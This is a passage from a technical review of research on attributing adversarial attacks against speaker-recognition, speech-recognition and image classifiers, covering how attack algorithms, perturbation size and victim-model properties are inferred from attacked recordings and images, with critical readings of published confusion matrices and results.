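LightResNet34, the 2021 network, recognised PGD-L1 so well partly because it gave that label to most of the doubtful recordings. It labelled 46.5 percent of the PGD-L2 attacks on speaker classification as PGD-L1. (Villalba and colleagues write 33 percent in their text, which matches their figure for verification attacks.) If PGD-L1 and PGD-L2 attacks were equally common, about a third of those it labelled PGD-L1 would be PGD-L2. In 2024, ECAPA-TDNN divided the doubtful recordings more evenly, but its average over the two classes was 64 percent, close to LightResNet34's 67. The two designs are rather different, so their similar averages suggest that the attacks themselves are hard to tell apart. An investigator would do better to report "PGD with an L1 or L2 limit", because LightResNet34 gave one of those two labels to 97.6 percent of PGD-L1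 attacks and 89.2 percent of PGD-L2 attacks.

Villalba and colleagues trained another network to recognise only an attack's norm, not its algorithm. It was right for 90.7 percent of the classification attacks and 86 percent of the verification attacks. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's signatures, the L2 attacks formed separate clusters for CW and PGD, although the training labels did not distinguish the two. A signature can therefore hold information about an attack that the labels left out, which is some reason to expect it to hold traces of the victim model too.

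Another network estimated the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation. At 60 decibels, the perturbation has a thousandth of the amplitude of the speech. The network put most recordings into the right 10-decibel bin or the one next to it. At 60 decibels, it chose the right bin for only 26.9 percent of recordings and classified 20.3 percent as benign speech. But only 316 attacks at that level had fooled the speaker network, compared with 1,738 at 50 decibels and 3,475 at 40.

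### From speaker attacks to speech recognition attacks

Villalba and colleagues also tried the signatures on attacks against Espresso, a Transformer-based speech recogniser. They attacked it with FGSM and the three versions of PGD, then ran the unchanged attack classifier on the attacked files. Its accuracy was 5 percent, and it labelled about half of the files as benign.

An accuracy of 5 percent is worse than random guessing among nine classes, but the signatures could still be informative if the classifier's boundaries were in the wrong places for the new recordings. Villalba and colleagues checked this by keeping the signature network unchanged and fitting a new classifier to its output. They used probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which splits each signature into a part shared by its class and a part that varies between recordings. They fitted it on 100 labelled samples,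 20 per class, and tested it on the other 1,900. Accuracy rose to 50 percent over five classes, and to 60 percent when they left out benign speech. Guessing among equally frequent classes would give 20 and 25 percent.

Several other things changed along with the victim model, so the drop from 90.2 percent does not by itself show that signatures depend heavily on that model.

| | Speaker attacks | Speech recognition attacks |
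|---|---|---|
| Victim model | Thin-ResNet34 speaker network | Transformer speech recogniser |
| Recordings | VoxCeleb, from YouTube | LibriSpeech, from audiobooks |
| Attack software | Their own | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library |
| Size limits | Random, from 0.000003 to 0.03 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Failed attacks | Removed | No removal mentioned |

The size limits alone might explain some of the errors. Villalba and colleagues do not say whether the limits in the speech recognition attacks apply to the plain norm or to a norm adjusted for length. If they apply to the plain norm, an L1 limit of 0.2 on a three-second recording allows an average change of only 0.000004 per sample, less than a seventh of the smallest step in a 16-bit audio file. Such an attack would be nearly indistinguishable from clean speech. The new back end classified a third of the PGD-L1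 attacks as benign speech and 43.7 percent of benign speech as PGD-L1. It did much better on FGSM and PGD-L∞, correctly identifying 71.8 and 62.8 percent of them respectively.

The SNR classifier handled the new recordings far better. It recognised 82 percent of benign speech, and for attacks with an SNR between 0 and 40 decibels, its estimate was within 10 decibels of the right value more than 88 percent of the time. So this kind of network could still detect the perturbations in the new corpus, and the difficulty was telling their types apart. Measuring how much of that difficulty comes from the victim model would require attacking a speaker network and a speech recogniser on the same recordings, with the same software and settings. No such experiment seems to exist.

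### Estimating the perturbation with AdvEst

A network that receives the whole recording has to find the perturbation underneath speech that is usually much louder and has nothing to do with the choice of algorithm. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, tried to remove the speech first. In training this is easy, because whoever generates the attacks has both x and x' and can subtract. For a recording of unknown origin, AdvEst uses a denoiser to estimate the clean speech x̂ and takes the difference:

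δ̂ = x' − x̂

Most speech denoisers target natural background noise, which is quite different from adversarial perturbations. After trying several designs, Joshi and colleagues chose a conditional generative adversarial network. Its generator, Conv-TasNet, a network designed to separate voices, converts the attacked waveform into a clean one. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the generator's output from real clean speech, while the generator learns to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real. A further loss term penalises differences between the spectra of the output and the true clean recording at several resolutions. Networks trained only to minimise such differences gave worse results.

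The experiments then varied what the signature network received in training and in testing:

| Training input | Test input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked recording x' | Attacked recording x' | 92.23 |
| True perturbation δ | True perturbation δ | 96.26 |
| Estimate δ̂ | Estimate δ̂ | 90.79 |
| True perturbation δ | Estimate δ̂ | 96.30 |

Training the network on true perturbations and testing it on estimated ones cut the error rate by about half, from 7.77 to 3.70 percent. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gain to the absence of speech in the training data, which prevents the network from learning chance associations between a voice and an attack. Testing on true perturbations as well changed the error rate by 0.04 points, or about four recordings in a test set of about 10,500 attacks, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

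The 90.79 percent is harder to understand. Training on estimates was worse than training on true perturbations, even though the test inputs were the same and a classifier usually does best when its training data resemble its test data. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the estimates being worse than the originals. It may also matter that the denoiser had learned from the same training attacks. Its errors on them could differ from its errors on new recordings, and a signature network trained on those estimates would then learn quirks absent from the test set. Anyone training a classifier for victim models should probably use true perturbations, which take no extra work to keep.

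The gain is small compared with that in the image experiment of *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, where accuracy was nearly twice as high on perturbations as on attacked images. The speech network already did well on whole recordings, perhaps partly because speech has pauses in which nothing louder covers the perturbation. But the two experiments also differed in the number of classes and in almost everything else.

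AdvEst reduced the share of PGD-L2 attacks that the network mislabelled as PGD-L1, but the network still had trouble telling the two apart. Accuracy on all other attacks was above 92 percent.

### Attacks that the classifier has never seen

All these accuracies are for a closed set. An investigator might have two suspicious recordings and want to know whether the same kind of attack produced both, even if that kind has no name. Villalba and colleagues call this *attack verification*. They compare the two signatures with PLDA, which gives a likelihood ratio of how much more probable the pair is if the attacks belong to the same class than if they don't. To test this on unfamiliar attacks, they left CW out of the training data.

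The EER was 12.6 percent for pairs of familiar attacks when the task was to match both algorithm and norm. For pairs of CW attacks, it was 41.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Joshi and colleagues reported lower EERs with AdvEst in 2022, at 5.14 percent for familiar attacks and 29.01 percent for unfamiliar ones. Their baseline without the denoiser had EERs of 8.88 and 36.53 percent. They suggest that the method could help forensic examiners decide whether two attacks come from the same attacker. The method gives only weak evidence of this, because attacks by two people using the same public toolkit would match, while attacks by one person using two algorithms would not.

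A related task is to decide whether an attack belongs to any known class at all, which is the open-set question from the first section applied to algorithms. Villalba and colleagues derive this score for it:

LLR = −log( (1/N) Σᵢ P(s, Sᵢ | same) / P(s, Sᵢ | different) )

Here s is the signature under test, Sᵢ are the stored signatures of known class i, and N is the number of known classes. If s closely resembles one of the classes, that class's term dominates the average and the score is strongly negative. If s resembles none of them, all the ratios are small and the score is positive, which suggests an unknown attack.

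With CW again in the role of the unknown attack, the results depended greatly on whether benign speech was in the test:

| Method | EER without benign speech (%) | EER with benign speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Villalba and colleagues, 2021 | 19 | 37.3 |
| AdvEst baseline, 2022 | 21.36 | 42.86 |
| True perturbation in training and testing, 2022 | 17.04 | 39.43 |
| True perturbation in training, estimate in testing, 2022 | 9.06 | 37.99 |

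The 9.06 percent is a large improvement, but it assumes that every recording is already known, without error, to contain an attack. With benign speech included, AdvEst's 37.99 percent is no better than the previous year's 37.3 percent. CW attacks are optimized to use the smallest perturbation that works, so they resemble clean speech more than the other attacks do. CW was the only unknown family in these tests, so the figures could be quite different for a louder new attack.

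Estimated perturbations did better here than true ones, 9.06 against 17.04 percent, which is also odd. Joshi and colleagues speculate that the denoiser fails on attacks it was not trained on, and that this failure moves those attacks' signatures away from the known classes. If so, the method partly detects unusual behaviour of the denoiser. Training the denoiser on more attacks could then weaken the effect, and ordinary distortion, such as that from a poor telephone line, might also produce it. There seems to be no published test of either possibility.

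Plain detection worked better in the 2024 experiments. Joshi and colleagues trained LightResNet34 on perturbations from the AdvEst denoiser to separate attacked from benign speech. The AUC was 0.982 on eight attack types computed on one speaker network, and 0.961 on a second dataset with four attack types computed on four speaker networks. The researchers attribute the decline to a smaller and less varied training set. They then trained the detector four more times on the second dataset, leaving out a different attack each time.

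| Attack missing from training | AUC, whole test set | AUC, missing attack and benign speech | EER, missing attack and benign speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L2 | 0.953 | 0.916 | 14.68 |
| FGSM | 0.968 | 0.983 | 4.46 |
| PGD-L2 | 0.955 | 0.956 | 9.50 |
| PGD-L∞ | 0.967 | 0.980 | 5.12 |

Joshi and colleagues claim in their abstract "no more than a 0.03 drop in performance for unknown attacks". This is true of the AUC over the whole test set, which never falls more than 0.03 below 0.982, but the detector had trained on most of the attacks in that set. On CW-L2 attacks alone, the detector not trained on them reached 0.916, which is 0.066 below 0.982 and 0.045 below the 0.961 of the detector trained on all four attacks. CW-L2 may simply be harder to detect. Joshi and colleagues give no separate CW-L2 figure for a detector trained on that attack, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due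 to unfamiliarity. Leaving FGSM or PGD-L∞ out of training slightly raised the AUC over the whole test set, so differences of less than 0.01 are probably chance variation between training runs.

### Work since 2024

Recent research on speech has concentrated on detection. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, note that the signature method works poorly on unknown attacks. They argue that nobody can list all attacks in advance, because perturbations vary with the algorithm, its continuous settings, the model, and the model's training data and loss. They train their detector, CODA-OCC, only on genuine speech. It maps recordings into a feature space, fits small spheres around the genuine ones, and classifies anything outside the spheres as an attack.

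CODA-OCC achieved an EER of 11.2 percent and an AUC of 0.95, compared with 19.8 percent and 0.90 for a detector that resynthesises the recording and checks whether the speaker score changes. CODA-OCC wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of genuine audiobook recordings but 19.9 percent of genuine recordings from VoxCeleb2. It may also be reacting partly to playback, because over 90 percent of the attacked recordings in the dataset had gone through a loudspeaker and a microphone, and Wang and colleagues describe no such treatment for the genuine speech.

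*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) also detects attacks by the change in the speaker score, here after a purifier tries to remove the perturbation. It sets its detection threshold from clean speech alone, so it needs no examples of attacks, but it reports only whether speech was attacked. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have continued the work on identifying the attack algorithm from speech.

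AdvSV 2.0, a dataset by Wang and colleagues, could be used to train a classifier that identifies the attack method or the models behind an attack. It holds about 630,000 attacked recordings, labelled by attack method and by the model or models used to compute the perturbation. These models are four speaker networks, used singly or in groups of three. One of them, RawNet3, works directly on the waveform instead of on spectral features. Wang and colleagues used the labels to measure how well attacks transfer and did not train a classifier to predict them.

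## The experiment that identifies the victim model in speaker recognition

To test victim attribution, Joshi and colleagues reused their method for recognising attack algorithms but changed the labels. They labelled each attacked recording with the speaker network they had used to compute the attack, and trained a classifier to identify that network. They presented the results in 2024 at Odyssey, a workshop on speaker recognition.

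### Four networks and four attacks

Three of the four victim models are closely related. ResNet34 is a 34-layer network that treats the spectrum of a recording as a picture, with filters that move along both time and frequency. LightResNet34, which the earlier studies attacked, has the same layout but fewer channels. SE-ResNet34 adds *squeeze-excitation* to ResNet34, which means it computes a weight for each frequency band from the whole recording and multiplies the band by that weight. The fourth model, ECAPA-TDNN, is structured differently, with filters that move only along time and take in all frequency bands at once.

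All four networks learned to identify the 5,994 speakers in the VoxCeleb2 development set from 90 percent of each speaker's recordings. When the same architectures are used for speaker verification, LightResNet34 is the least accurate, with an EER of 1.59 percent on the standard VoxCeleb1 test. The other three have EERs between 0.62 and 0.73 percent.

Joshi and colleagues attacked each network with four types of white-box, untargeted attack: FGSM, PGD under an L2 limit, PGD under an L∞ limit, and CW-L2. They used four types instead of eight to save computing time and to keep confusion between norms from interfering with learning the victims. They again kept only successful attacks, which left 127,261 recordings: 108,097 for training, 12,836 for validation and 6,328 for testing.

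They put attacks on recordings that had trained the victim models into the classifier's training and validation sets, and attacks on the remaining recordings into its test set. The classifier therefore never trained on another version of a test recording. The victim models had not processed the test recordings before the attack either, as is normal when an attacker starts from a recording of his own voice.

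The classifier was a LightResNet34 with one class for each victim model and none for clean speech, so it needed a separate detector to find attacks. On the same dataset, the detector had an EER of 8.89 percent. If the two networks made their errors independently, they would detect and correctly attribute about 66 percent of attacks. The classifier would also assign a victim model to every clean recording that the detector flagged by mistake.

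The paper doesn't make clear whether the classifier received the attacked recordings themselves or perturbations estimated with the AdvEst denoiser. Joshi and colleagues say that they used the denoiser for detection but not for comparing classifier architectures. For the victim experiment, they say only that they trained on "adversarial utterances", which suggests whole recordings. In that case, adding the denoiser might improve the result, since it halved the error rate for attack algorithms. If they did use it, the classifier could have recognised attacks on LightResNet34 by how well the denoiser had worked, because they had trained the denoiser on attacks against a single LightResNet34 network and it might remove such perturbations more cleanly than others.

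### Working through the confusion matrix

The published matrix does not label its axes, but each row sums to 100 percent, apart from rounding, so the rows represent the true victim models.

| True victim model | Test files | Named ECAPA-TDNN (%) | Named SE-ResNet34 (%) | Named ResNet34 (%) | Named LightResNet34 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1,582 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| SE-ResNet34 | 1,521 | 2.9 | 59.5 | 23.9 | 13.7 |
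| ResNet34 | 1,522 | 1.5 | 19.3 | 54.7 | 24.5 |
| LightResNet34 | 1,703 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 81.1 |

The four rates of correct classification, weighted by the number of test files, average 72.28 percent, the accuracy that Joshi and colleagues report. A classifier that always answered LightResNet34 would be right for 26.9 percent of the files. If the files are independent, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a lucky choice of recordings cannot explain the result.

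Joshi and colleagues give no accuracy for families of models, but it can be calculated from the matrix and the file counts. The classifier recognised about 1,455 of the 1,582 attacks on ECAPA-TDNN. It attributed about 4,654 of the 4,746 attacks on the three ResNets to a ResNet, whether or not it was the right one. It therefore placed 96.5 percent of all test files in the right family. Always answering "ResNet" would score 75.0 percent, because three of the four victims are ResNets. Weighting the two families equally gives the classifier an accuracy of 95 percent.

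The classifier was much less accurate at identifying which ResNet was the victim. Of the 4,654 ResNet attacks that it attributed to a ResNet, it identified the right one for about 3,119, or 67 percent. Guessing among the three networks would give 33 percent, and always answering LightResNet34 would give 36 percent.

Within the family, the classifier more often confused networks with more similar designs. SE-ResNet34 and LightResNet34 each differ from ResNet34 in one respect and from each other in two. Averaged over both directions, the classifier confused SE-ResNet34 with ResNet34 in about 22 percent of cases and LightResNet34 with ResNet34 in about 18 percent, but SE-ResNet34 with LightResNet34 in 9.5 percent. ResNet34 was the hardest network to recognise, perhaps because it closely resembles two other candidates, while each of the others closely resembles one or none.

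The classifier also named LightResNet34 too often. It gave that answer for about 2,037 files, although only 1,703 were attacks on that network. It was right 68 percent of the time when it named LightResNet34, compared with 94 percent when it named ECAPA-TDNN. LightResNet34 had the most training examples, but only 27 percent of the total, which seems too small a share to explain the bias.

A more interesting possible explanation is that the classifier is itself a LightResNet34. Perturbations computed on a LightResNet34 might disturb the classifier more than perturbations computed on a different architecture, even though the classifier was trained for another task. Testing a classifier with a different architecture would show whether this matters. One table in the paper is captioned as such a comparison for victim models, but its rows are attack types and its figures are those of the attack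 classification experiment.

### Architecture or weights

The 6,328 test files involve only four networks. Joshi and colleagues do not mention repeated training runs, so there was apparently one trained network for each architecture. The classifier may have learned something that any ECAPA-TDNN would leave in a perturbation, or something peculiar to the weights of the one attacked. No analysis of these files can show which, because every attack on that architecture targeted the same weights.

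Joshi and colleagues suspect that ECAPA-TDNN was easiest to recognise because its architecture is so different from those of the other three models, all ResNets. In a two-dimensional plot of the classifier's signatures, the attacks on ECAPA-TDNN form a clearly separate cluster. Striding is one possible source of this difference. ResNets for speaker recognition usually halve the frame rate several times, which should leave ripples in the attack with periods of up to 80 milliseconds, while ECAPA-TDNN normally keeps the full frame rate until it pools. The three ResNets probably all stride in the same way, so ripples would show that the victim was a ResNet but not which one, and the matrix shows roughly that pattern.

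A difference in front ends would produce the same pattern. If the ECAPA-TDNN and the ResNets received different numbers of mel bands, their gradients would be restricted to different sets of directions. The classifier could then recognise the front end without learning anything about the network behind it. The paper does not give the front-end settings of its victims. Anyone with the perturbations could look for the ripples directly by averaging the energy of δ at each position within an 80-millisecond cycle.

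Weights probably leave traces too. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which is about protecting fine-tuned speech recognisers against transferred attacks, includes a surrogate that differs from its target only in the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. It argues that even when two models share the same training data, their training runs can diverge and reduce the overlap between the perturbations that work on each, while some basic directions remain common to both. The common directions could help to identify a model's design, and the differences could help to identify a particular copy. But the experiment measures how strong the attacks are, and a difference in strength does not guarantee that a classifier could recognise the model.

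Separating the effect of architecture from that of weights would require training each design several times. Five runs of each of the four designs would give 20 victim models. One classifier would be trained to identify the architecture from attacks on four runs of each design, then tested on attacks on the fifth. If its accuracy stayed high, it would have learned something about the architecture. Another classifier would be trained to distinguish the five runs of a single design, where guessing is right 20 percent of the time. If it beat that rate, the attacks would also carry information about the weights.

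An experiment with 20 victim networks would need around 640,000 successful attacks, at about 32,000 per network as in the 2024 dataset. Generating them would take a lot of computation, but Wang and colleagues produced a dataset of about that size in AdvSV 2.0. A smaller experiment might also be enough, because the number of networks matters more here than the number of recordings.

### How much perturbation size could explain

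Joshi and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so how easily each victim was fooled affected which attacks entered the dataset. It contains 34,936 attacks on LightResNet34 and 30,061 on SE-ResNet34. If the researchers tried the same number on each, LightResNet34 was easier to fool, and the successful attacks on it could be quieter on average. The classifier may have used this difference in loudness, since Villalba and colleagues showed in their signal-to-noise experiment that similar networks can estimate loudness well.

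For FGSM and PGD, however, loudness can reveal only a little about the victim, because the recipe draws the size limits from the same distribution whichever network is under attack. Loud attacks presumably fool nearly every network and survive in similar numbers, so the victims differ mainly in how many quiet attacks survive. The largest total for any victim is only 16 percent above the smallest, so these differences can't be large. Loudness can reveal more for CW-L2, because the size of a CW perturbation depends directly on how fragile the victim is.

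A rough calculation shows how much CW could contribute. Joshi and colleagues do not say how many attacks of each type the dataset contains. In their larger dataset of attacks on LightResNet34, CW-L2 accounts for 37 percent of the training attacks of these four types. Its share is probably around 40 percent here, since the sturdier networks would have lost more of the other attacks. Suppose that loudness gave away the victim of every CW attack, which is surely too generous. The classifier would still need the following accuracies on FGSM and PGD attacks to reach its overall results:

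| Task | Overall accuracy (%) | Always giving the most common answer (%) | Accuracy needed on FGSM and PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of four networks | 72.3 | 27 | 54 |
| Choose between ECAPA-TDNN and ResNet | 96.5 | 75 | 94 |
| Name the ResNet, if the family is right | 67 | 36 | 45 |

So loudness probably doesn't explain the overall accuracy or how well the classifier separates ECAPA-TDNN from the ResNets. It could explain a good part of the classifier's success at telling the ResNets apart. On FGSM and PGD attacks, the classifier may have done only nine points better at that task than always guessing the most common answer.

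The calculation also bears on how much of the gradient an attack must preserve for the victim model to be identifiable. FGSM and PGD, as Villalba and colleagues implement them, keep only the signs of the gradient at each step. An accuracy of 54 percent on these attacks would be about twice the accuracy of guessing, so the signs alone seem to be enough to identify a network fairly often. Joshi and colleagues could check this by reporting accuracy separately for each attack type.

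Two further checks would also need no new attacks. Training a simple classifier on only each file's attack type and signal-to-noise ratio would show how well these two properties predict the victim. The researchers could then retrain the full classifier on a subset in which every victim has the same number of files for each attack type and each 10-decibel bin. If accuracy stayed near 72 percent, they could rule out loudness as the main clue.

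Matching files by perturbation size has a drawback for CW. The files from a fragile network would come from recordings that were unusually hard to attack, and those from a robust network would come from unusually easy ones. The classifier might learn to tell hard recordings from easy ones. For FGSM and PGD, a cleaner design would use the same recordings to attack every victim, with the same fixed perturbation limits, and keep the failed attacks too.

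### New attacks and new victims

The training and test attacks came from the same corpus, algorithms and open-source toolkit, Hyperion. Joshi and colleagues held some attacks out of training when they tested detection, but they report no such experiment for identifying victim models. The classifier might fail on new attacks, since attack signatures generalised poorly to unseen algorithms and to attacks on a speech recogniser.

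A first test could use the existing dataset, training the victim classifier on three attack types and testing it on the fourth. If its accuracy on CW-L2 fell to about 25 percent (chance level for four networks) after training on FGSM and PGD, the classifier would have learned how each victim responds to particular algorithms, and an investigator could use it only on attacks it had trained on. A second test would use another library to attack the same four networks. Two implementations of the same algorithm can scale, clip or round the waveform differently, and a classifier may depend on such details without anyone noticing.

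The attacks were also all untargeted, but the caller at the bank needs a targeted one. The two kinds can follow different gradients on the same network. AdvSV 2.0 could help here, because all of its attacks are targeted.

Every victim model in the test set had also appeared in training. This limits the family result in particular, since the 96.5 percent accuracy covers only three ResNets and one ECAPA-TDNN. To test whether the classifier can place an unfamiliar ResNet in the right family, Joshi and colleagues could leave ResNet34 out of training and then run the classifier on attacks against it. If it can, it should label nearly all of those attacks LightResNet34 or SE-ResNet34. The same test for time-delay networks would require new attacks on a second one, such as the older x-vector design, because ECAPA-TDNN is the only one in the dataset.

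The same experiment would show whether the classifier can recognise that a victim model is new. Villalba and colleagues used a score to detect unknown attack algorithms. It would work just as well with victim models as the classes, but nobody seems to have tried it.

The experiment was probably harder than a real case in one respect, because a single team trained all four victim models on the same recordings. Public models come from different groups and may differ in training data, front end and loss as well as architecture, which could make their perturbations easier to tell apart. These extra differences would also make it harder to know which of them a classifier relied on. That matters if a company retrains a public model and the investigator wants to know whether the old classifier still applies.

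Speech recognisers need a separate experiment because they lack the pooling that spreads an attack on a speaker recognition model over the whole recording. A fair comparison would involve attacking several speech recognisers under the same conditions, with each design trained more than once. Joshi and colleagues instead plan to add more victim models, a wider range of attack settings, black-box attacks, and adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

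### Other direct evidence from audio

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the experiment, or an attempt to identify the victim model from attacks on speech recognisers or audio language models (which take spoken input and answer in text or speech). The direct evidence from audio is therefore a single experiment on four speaker-recognition networks.

Research on synthetic speech is much more active, and some of it tries to trace a fake recording to the model that generated it. Good results there are weak evidence for victim attribution, because a speech generator produces every sample of the recording, while a victim model only influences a faint signal added to someone else's recording. Researchers in that field have two practices that victim attribution also needs. They distinguish between identifying a system and identifying one fixed set of its weights, and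 they test their methods on generators absent from training.

*SHERLOC* (2026) continues the research that DARPA's programme began. It presents a general framework for inferring properties of an attacker from the attacks a defender observes, building on findings that perturbations can have geometric or statistical patterns characteristic of the attacker. However, it provides no evidence about speech.

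A closer relative in audio starts from a known perturbation and asks about an unknown model. *TTS-Guard* (2026) is a method for checking who owns a text-to-speech model. It relies on perturbations designed to affect some speaker encoders, the networks that turn a voice into an embedding, and not others. It computes δ by minimising

(1/|S|) Σ_{M∈S} λ_M ‖E_M(x + δ) − E_M(y)‖₂ − (1/|D|) Σ_{M∈D} λ_M ‖E_M(x + δ) − E_M(y)‖₂

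Here S is a set of "shadow" models, D is a set of decoys, E_M is the speaker encoder of model M, and y is a recording of another speaker. The weight λ_M compensates for the different sizes of the embeddings. The first term moves the altered recording's embedding toward the other speaker's on the shadow models, and the second moves it away on the decoys.

The second term is meant to make the perturbation specific to a family of models. An ordinary attack has no such term, so any trace of the victim model in its perturbation is accidental. An attacker who relies on surrogates has a reason to make the perturbation less specific by including as many models as possible in the first term.

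## Experiments that infer victim model properties from attacked images

Small image classifiers take little computation to train and attack, so image researchers have varied the victim model far more systematically than Joshi and colleagues could with speech. The largest experiment, by Yao and colleagues, covered 135 victim models. Two smaller studies had already used adversarial examples to tell architectures apart in 2021, though Yao and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to infer a victim's properties this way.

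### Two or three candidate architectures

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* tested whether a classifier could identify the victim model from an attacked image. The victim was one of three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG16 or ResNet50, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. It tested each attack algorithm separately. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 50 percent for CW to 83 percent for FGSM under an L∞ limit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it ranged from 84 to 100 percent.

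The study does not explain the gap between the two datasets. MNIST digits have a uniform background, where nothing masks a perturbation, much as in a pause in speech. A plain background also makes the size of a perturbation easy to measure, and size can be a clue to the victim because some models need larger perturbations than others. The researchers tried to rule out this clue by binning the attacks by perturbation size, but the classes were too unevenly represented within the bins to draw a conclusion.

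In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) used larger photographs (256 by 256 pixels) and attacked ResNet50 and VGG16 with FGSM and PGD at several settings. Their attacks were targeted, as was the attack on the bank, while the speech experiment used untargeted attacks. Their classifier, also a ResNet50, chose among 12 combinations of victim, algorithm and settings, plus a class for clean images.

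Adding up the cells of their confusion matrix shows that the classifier identified the victim correctly for about 96 percent of attacked images, if every combination counts equally, and for 99.9 percent of PGD attacks. These figures ignore whether its other answers were right. Nearly all the errors were on FGSM attacks that changed each pixel value by one level out of 255, where it was still right about 75 percent of the time. It mistook ResNet50 for VGG16 more often than the reverse. These results therefore don't support the suspicion, raised by the speech results, that a classifier favours victims that share its design.

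Goebel and colleagues also tried two filters that bring out faint noise. One subtracts each pixel's surroundings from it, and the other counts how often each pair of values occurs side by side. Both improved the separation of clean, FGSM and PGD images, but accuracy in identifying the victim model, measured the same way as before, fell from 96 percent to 79 and 83 percent. Preprocessing that helps identify the attack algorithm can evidently remove evidence of the victim model.

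### The parsing network and the perturbation estimator

Yao and colleagues wanted to infer a victim's properties and not only its name, a task they call *model parsing*. They built image classifiers that differ in four properties:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11, VGG13 |
| Kernel size (width of the convolution filters in pixels) | 3, 5, 7 |
| Activation function (the nonlinear step after a layer) | ReLU, tanh, ELU |
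| Sparsity (share of weights set to zero) | 0%, 37.5%, 62.5% |

The networks cover every combination, so there are 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 of them. The seven attack types are FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack (a group of attacks built around an adaptive form of PGD), SquareAttack, and two methods, NES and ZO-signSGD, that estimate the gradient by querying the victim.

All the victims were attacked on the same images, which came from the part of each dataset not used to train the victims. Yao and colleagues trained the parser on attacks against 80 percent of these images and tested it on attacks against the rest. The size limits were also the same for all victims, and the paper doesn't mention removing failed FGSM or PGD attacks. The size of an FGSM perturbation therefore carries almost no information about the victim. This setup is close to the cleaner design that the speech experiment lacked.

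The parser is a small network with four convolutional layers and about 150,000 parameters. Its last shared layer feeds four outputs, or *heads*, one for each property. Training minimises the sum of the four classification losses, so the shared layers have to extract features that help with any of the properties. Yao and colleagues kept the parser simple partly to avoid bias from its architecture.

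The parser works best on the perturbation itself, which an investigator rarely has. They therefore put a denoising network called DnCNN in front of it to estimate δ from x'. After training the two networks separately, they trained them together to minimise

β · |g(x') − δ| + Σᵢ CE(hᵢ(g(x')), yᵢ)

Here g(x') is the estimated perturbation, |·| is the mean absolute error, hᵢ is the parser's output for property i, yᵢ is the true value, CE is the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers, and β is 1. The first term rewards an accurate estimate. The second rewards an estimate that keeps the details the parser needs to identify the victim, even if those details contribute little to the overall error. In the best AdvEst setup for speech, the two networks did not adapt to each other in this way.

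### Accuracy from the image, the estimate and the true perturbation

The next table covers CIFAR-10 attacks on the 27 versions of ResNet9. The architecture is fixed, and each of the other three properties has three values, so random guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time. The figures are averages over the properties, and each attack type has its own parser.

| Attack | Attacked image x' (%) | Estimated perturbation (%) | True perturbation δ (%) |
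|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80 | 94.15 | 96.89 |
| PGD, L∞ | 66.62 | 83.20 | 95.07 |
| PGD, L2 | 53.42 | 82.58 | 99.64 |
| CW, L2 | 35.42 | 64.46 | 96.66 |
| NES | 40.80 | 58.85 | 83.33 |
| ZO-signSGD | 42.48 | 61.20 | 84.87 |
| SquareAttack, L∞ | 38.92 | 44.14 | 44.37 |

The true FGSM perturbation consists of little more than the signs of a single gradient, yet the parser recovered the victim model's properties from it with 96.89 percent accuracy. At least on images, then, those signs are enough to infer the properties, which the speech data had not settled.

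The victim model's properties are hard to infer from images attacked with CW or SquareAttack, for different reasons. A CW perturbation contains plenty of information about the victim, but it is so faint that the parser does hardly better than chance when given only the attacked image. Estimating the perturbation first recovers about half of the possible gain over chance. With SquareAttack, the parser does almost as well on the estimated perturbation as on the true one, but it is not far above chance on either. A better denoiser would not help, because SquareAttack's random search puts little information about the model into δ.

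L2 attacks give the highest accuracy when the true perturbation is available, as expected if L2 perturbations preserve the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. When only the attacked image is available, they give lower accuracy than L∞ attacks, probably because their perturbations are smaller. At the limits used here, the L2 version of PGD changes pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 2.3 levels out of 255, whereas the L∞ version can change every value by up to 8.

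Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many pixels as in CIFAR-10 images, so the same L2 norm spread over the whole image gives half the average change. For PGD attacks on ResNet18 with an L2 limit of 0.25, accuracy from the estimated perturbation was 70.17 percent on CIFAR-10 but 35.68 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, close to guessing. Accuracy from the true perturbation was above 99 percent on both. When the limit on Tiny-ImageNet rose to 1, which allows an average change of 2.3 levels, accuracy from the estimate was 88.81 percent. At the same average change on CIFAR-10, it was 84.70 percent. The change per pixel therefore seems to predict the estimator's success much better than the norm of the whole perturbation does.

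In experiments by Yao and colleagues, stronger FGSM attacks made the victim model's properties easier to infer. Accuracy from the attacked image rose from 60.13 to 90.16 percent as ε increased from 4/255 to 16/255. They conclude that this holds for stronger attacks in general, but accuracy from the true perturbations of PGD under an L∞ limit fell from 96.02 to 91.28 percent. Each PGD step follows a different gradient, so a longer path through the space of images may obscure evidence of the victim model.

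The low figures for attacked images also depend on the parser. The ResNet50 classifier of Goebel and colleagues identified the victim model for most attacks that changed pixels by a single level, without using a perturbation estimator. Their task was easier because it involved two very different victim models, but a parser with 150,000 parameters may be too small to detect a faint perturbation in a photograph.

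### Evidence of the victim and evidence of the algorithm

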